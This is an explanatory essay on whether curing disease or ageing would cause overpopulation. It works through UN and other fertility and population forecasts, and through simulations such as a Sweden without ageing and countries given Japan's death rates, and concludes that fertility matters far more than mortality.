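A medical breakthrough in the 2030s would come when population growth is already slowing. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% in 2013.

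Most of the coming population growth has little to do with future medicine. Population momentum, the growth that occurs because so many people today are young, accounts for 79% of the increase the UN expects by 2054, or about 1.4 billion people. The population has already peaked in 63 countries and territories, which have 28% of the world's people.

The UN has repeatedly lowered its population projections. According to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), the UN projected in 2019 that the world's population would reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing, and in 2022 that it would peak at 10.4 billion in 2086. New editions of the projections usually appear every two years, but in November 2026 the UN Population Division's website still featured the 2024 edition.

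### Why forecasters disagree about the peak

Other forecasters expect an earlier and lower peak. The table includes two older projections that More describes, from the Wittgenstein Centre in Austria and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle. The lowest projection comes from *Terra Incognita*, a paper that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick circulated in August 2026, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

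| Forecaster | Peak population (billions) | Year of peak |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 2024 | 10.3 | Mid-2080s |
| Wittgenstein Centre, 2018 | 9.8 | 2070–80 |
| IHME, 2020 | 9.7 | 2064 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | About 9 | About 2056 |

Part of the disagreement is about how many children women are having now, which demographers have to estimate because many poor countries do not register every birth. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists current estimates of the world's total fertility rate as 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the UN and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau, which projects 10.9 billion people in 2100. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put global replacement fertility at about 2.20 and think the world has probably just fallen below it. In recent data from 37 countries, they found 1.65 million (9.3%) fewer births than the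 UN had projected.

Forecasters also disagree about whether very low fertility will recover. The UN's method projects larger rises from low levels than newer methods do, according to *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026). By 2006, fertility had fallen below 1.5 births per woman in 55 countries and territories. It later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, which seemed to support the UN's method. But 32 of those 40 have since dropped back below 1.5.

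Many of those recoveries came from changes in when women had children. If women in a country all put off having a child for two years, yearly births drop and then recover, even though each woman still has the same number of children in the end. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, avoid this problem by counting how many children women have had by the end of their childbearing years. Where that number has fallen low, it has not risen again. More women have no children, and mothers have smaller families. Government payments to parents can raise births in a given year without much changing the lifetime total. Geruso and Spears conclude that low fertility is likely to last, though they regard future birth rates as uncertain.

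Sawyer (2026), in *New Paper*, reposts Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's own guesses, which are lower still. They expect fertility near 1 in East Asia, about 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe, and they expect only very religious societies to hold at 1.8. They add that AI, or a change in the population's makeup, could alter all of this.

Africa matters most for the size of the peak. Women there have almost four children on average, and the UN assumes that this will fall below three by 2050 and approach two by 2100. A faster fall would make the peak come sooner. Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think* cites Fernández-Villaverde's observation that a peak around 2055 matches the UN's low-fertility scenario, in which women eventually have half a child fewer than in its main projection. That difference makes the peak about 30 years earlier and 1.3 billion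 people lower.

### What if nobody died?

About 132 million babies are born each year. If all deaths stopped tomorrow, the population would grow by that number in the first year, or 1.6%. That is nearly twice today's growth rate but below the 1960s peak of just over 2%.

If births stayed at 132 million a year, the growth rate would fall as the population grew. It would reach 1% after 38 years, when the world had 13.2 billion people. By 2100 there would be about 18 billion.

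In 2002 Olshansky made the same point about the United States, in a presentation that More quotes. With 15 births a year per 1,000 people and no deaths, he said, the population would grow more slowly than it did during the postwar baby boom. He put the doubling time at 53 years, although steady growth of 1.5% would double a population in 46 years. The American birth rate has since dropped to about 11 per 1,000, so without deaths or immigration the population would now grow by 1.1% a year.

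Falling fertility would limit growth much more. With 1.5 children per woman, each generation is about 0.73 times the size of the last. A hundred young people would have 73 children, 53 grandchildren, 39 great-grandchildren and so on. Even if the family line continued forever, the total number of descendants would be limited:

0.73 + 0.73² + 0.73³ + … = 0.73 / (1 − 0.73) ≈ 2.7

The 100 young people would therefore have about 270 descendants in all. About four billion people are now under 31, with most of their childbearing ahead of them. If fertility fell to 1.5 everywhere at once and nobody ever died again, those four billion would eventually have about 11 billion descendants. The world's population would be about 14 billion in 2100 and would approach 19 billion over several centuries.

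These figures are upper limits, because some people would still die whatever medicine achieved. The population could exceed them only if people had more children than assumed in the calculation.

### How much would cures add?

The UN's population projection already assumes some medical progress, with world life expectancy rising from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. Since population settles at annual births times life expectancy, four more years of life would eventually add about half a billion people, compared with death rates staying as they are. Perhaps half of that increase would come by 2054, because life expectancy rises gradually.

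*Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* (Gietel-Basten, Pothisiri and Scherbov, 2025) tested a much larger and more sudden improvement. It took the UN's 2022 projections, removed migration and gave each country Japan's death rates from 2022 onwards. Japan has the highest life expectancy in the world, at more than 84 years. The table shows the effect on seven countries' populations in 2050, in millions.

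| Country | With the UN's expected death rates | With Japan's death rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 130 | 149 | 15% |
| India | 1,686 | 1,849 | 10% |
| Brazil | 231 | 248 | 8% |
| China | 1,327 | 1,413 | 6% |
| United States | 339 | 356 | 5% |
| Germany | 73.6 | 75.9 | 3% |
| Spain | 43.0 | 43.2 | 0.5% |

India's life expectancy was about 67 in 2021, during the pandemic, so the experiment adds roughly 17 years at once. After almost three decades, the population is only a tenth larger. In the experiment, China would still end up with fewer people than it has now.

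Lower death rates would nearly stop population decline in eastern Europe. Without migration, the combined population of 13 European countries that face large losses would fall from 267.3 million to 233.5 million by 2050. With Japan's death rates, it would fall only to 265.6 million. An immediate jump to replacement fertility would prevent less of the decline, leaving 253.2 million people.

Gietel-Basten and colleagues conclude that governments worried about population decline should invest in health before trying to raise births. Ending the comparison in 2050 favours this conclusion, because few of the extra children in the fertility scenario will have had children of their own by then. Over a century, higher fertility would add far more people than lower mortality. The results are still clear evidence against overcrowding in the next few decades, because most of the countries where cures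 would add the largest share of people are losing population or soon will be.

Cures could push death rates below Japan's. If AI-driven medicine reduced death rates at every adult age by an unprecedented 5% a year for 20 years, people would live about 11 years longer. With roughly 110 million people a year living that much longer, about 1.2 billion more people would eventually be alive at once. Adding them to Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's peak of 9 billion gives 10.2 billion, almost exactly the peak the UN already expects. Ashwin and colleagues estimated that eliminating every ageing-related disease would add 17.4 years of life, which by the same arithmetic would mean about 1.9 billion more people.

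### Sweden without ageing

In *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (2010), the demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova studied what would happen to population if medicine stopped ageing altogether. They started with Sweden's 9.1 million people in 2005 and projected each age group forward 100 years, using that year's birth rates and several sets of death rates. They chose Sweden for its detailed and accurate records.

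| What happens to ageing | Who receives treatment | Change in population by 2105 |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as before | Nobody | −33% |
| Stops at 60 | 10% of people | −28% |
| Stops at 60 | 10% at first, then 1% more each year, up to 95% | −13.5% |
| Stops at 60 | Everyone | +22% |
| Reverses from 60, until the risk of death is that of a ten-year-old | Everyone | +22% |
| Reverses from 40 in the same way | Everyone | +47% |

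If ageing stopped at 60, people would still die, but their annual risk of death would stay at that of a 60-year-old, which is a little under 1% for men and just over 0.5% for women. Half of men would live beyond 134 rather than 84, and half of women beyond 180 rather than 88.

The two scenarios with a 22% rise in population are hard to reconcile. Reversing ageing from 60 would prevent far more deaths among old people than merely stopping it, so the population should end up larger. One of the figures may be wrong, and the 22% for reversal looks too low.

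*Demographic consequences of defeating ageing* (2010) summarises an earlier version of the study, in which ageing stopped at 50 and Sweden's population rose from 9.1 million to 13.3 million in 50 years. The summary calls this a 35% rise, but by its own figures the rise is 46%. Gavrilov and Gavrilova described the response as surprisingly slow, and it is slow for a change that nearly abolishes death from old age. Sweden had about 100,000 births in 2005, so at that rate it could have added only about five million people in 50 years even if nobody had died. But a 46% rise over 50 years is about 0.8% a year, close to the world's present growth rate, and it would have a noticeable effect on a country's housing and roads.

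*An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* explains that when women have fewer than two children on average, the population approaches an upper limit rather than growing explosively in a "chain reaction". Because some people would still die each year, the population would peak and then start to shrink, long after the first people took the treatment.

Sweden's experience since 2005 shows why the projection might be too high or too low. Fertility there has fallen from about 1.8 children per woman to about 1.4, so a new projection would have fewer births. But the population has grown to about 10.6 million instead of shrinking, largely because of immigration. Migration doesn't add to the world's population, but it can make a country much more crowded than a projection based on births and deaths suggests.

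Gavrilov and Gavrilova accept that higher fertility would change their results. They did not study the whole world, which has higher fertility and a younger population than Sweden.

### Lives of 120 years and of 1,000

In *Life Extension and Overpopulation*, Davoudpour and Davis revised a formula from Davis's book *New Methuselahs* to include deaths from causes other than ageing. They found that a life expectancy of 120 would not significantly increase population at the fertility rates of developed countries. But stopping ageing completely, so that people lived 1,000 years on average, could cause severe overpopulation even at very low fertility. People would reach that average if accidents and other causes killed one in 1,000 of them each year, whatever their age.

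A simpler calculation shows why the two cases differ. If everyone dies at the same age, the population equals the number of births in the last 80, 120 or 1,000 years, depending on how long people live. The next table uses the earlier imaginary country, with 80 million people, a million births a year and 30 years between generations. Life expectancy changes just as fertility moves to 1.5 or 2.5. At those fertility rates, each generation is 0.73 or 1.22 times the size of the last. Populations are in millions.

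| Children per woman | Age at death | After 40 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 80 | 73 | 44 | 15 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 120 | 113 | 82 | 29 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 113 | 142 | 164 | 171 |
| 2.5 | 80 | 86 | 120 | 234 | 454 |
| 2.5 | 120 | 126 | 162 | 312 | 605 |
| 2.5 | 1,000 | 126 | 222 | 497 | 1,031 |

At a fertility rate of 1.5, living to 120 makes the population 41% larger after 40 years, but a century after the change it has almost returned to its original size. This supports Davoudpour and Davis over the long run, although a country would still have to house the extra people in the meantime. If people live to 1,000, the population doubles and then almost stops growing, because hardly any children are being born by then. Whether a doubling counts as severe depends on how well the country could feed and house twice as many people.

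At a fertility rate of 2.5, the country becomes overcrowded however long people live. After 200 years, its population is larger with 80-year lives than it would be with 1,000-year lives and a fertility rate of 1.5. Overcrowding comes sooner when people live longer. The population doubles in 64 years if people live for 1,000 years, but takes well over a century to double if they live for 80.

### Where women still have large families

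More than a tenth of countries, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, have fertility rates of four or more births per woman. The UN expects the populations of nine countries, including Angola, Niger and Somalia, to double between 2024 and 2054.

Suppose women have six children each, about the rate in Chad and Somalia, and new medicine raises girls' chance of surviving to childbearing age from 85% to 99%. By Vogl's formula, long-run population growth would rise from 3.1% to 3.7% a year, making the population about 17% larger after 30 years than it would have been. Roodman thinks it plausible that lower fertility would offset a third to a half of that increase in such countries. The rest would still be a heavy extra burden for a country whose population was going to double anyway.

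Preventing every death before the age of five would have a small effect on world population growth. Just under five million children died that young in 2023, so saving all of them would add at most five million people a year to a population that already grows by about 70 million.

*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* argues that longer lives would reduce the world's population. It notes that the longest-lived societies, such as Japan and Italy, have so few births that they are shrinking, and it claims that births fell by more than deaths when malaria declined. But births rose for a time after the malaria campaigns in Sri Lanka and Africa, and helping 80-year-olds in Japan or Italy live longer would not cause anyone to have fewer children.

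### Longer childbearing years

A treatment that slowed ageing might also delay menopause, which the calculations above leave out. Hughes, Kuhn and colleagues (2015) included this effect in *Opportunities and challenges of a world with negligible senescence*. They used International Futures, a computer model that links population to economics, energy and food, to simulate a world in which deaths from disease almost disappear over 20 years and people also remain fertile.

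In the results quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence* (2015), the world has 14.8 billion people in 2100 and is still growing, compared with 10.1 billion in the ordinary forecast. The total could be as low as 11.6 billion or as high as 20 billion, depending on how people use their extra fertile years and whether governments try to limit births. Fertility assumptions therefore change the total by up to 8.4 billion people, more than the 4.7 billion that the treatment adds in the main case.

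In this model, the larger population strains food supplies, and Hughes and colleagues think reducing undernourishment might become nearly impossible without new ways of producing food. Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for anti-ageing research, objects that they underestimate new technology in farming and energy. In the model, nearly everyone receives the treatment, which costs $5,000 for each healthy year added, with steep discounts for poor countries. Hughes and colleagues estimate that at $10,000, even the richest countries could not provide it widely. If only rich countries could afford it, most of the people living longer would be in places with low fertility.

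Longer fertile lives could slow population growth if people had the same number of children but had them later. If nobody died and women had their two children at 60 instead of 30, each generation would take twice as long to arrive, and the population would grow half as fast. Births would also drop for some years as people postponed children they had planned to have soon.

Growth would be much faster if people used the extra years to raise more than one family. Suppose women live 1,000 years and have one child at 30 and another every 100 years. Each woman would have ten children in her lifetime, and the population would grow by about 0.5% a year, doubling roughly every 130 years, even though nine women in ten would have no baby in any one decade. This is why Davoudpour and Davis suggest that a society might need to limit how often people have children, as well as how many they have.

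Most couples in rich countries stop at one or two children long before menopause, which suggests that many people would not want ten. But these couples decide while building careers and expecting only one period of family life. Nobody knows whether someone in good health at 150, whose children left home a century earlier, would want more children.

### If fertility recovers

Even without longer fertile lives, fertility could rise because some groups keep having large families. Suppose 5% of young people belong to communities where women average four children, women elsewhere average 1.5, and all children follow their parents' example. For every 100 people in the present generation, there are 79 in the next and 70 in the one after that. Generations then start to grow. In the third generation from now, the communities with large families account for half of all births, and the fourth, after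 about 120 years, is as large as the present one.

Such groups exist, but few have kept their children in the group and their families large for so long. Some children leave, and fertility has been falling in religious countries too. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* quotes Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's analysis of 236 national fertility trends since 1950. After removing the part common to all countries, they found that 219 of the trends are downward and that none of those 219 has levelled off. A recovery that lifted the world well above replacement would have to reverse nearly all of them. It would also take generations to produce a crowded world, so governments would have decades of birth records in which to see it coming.
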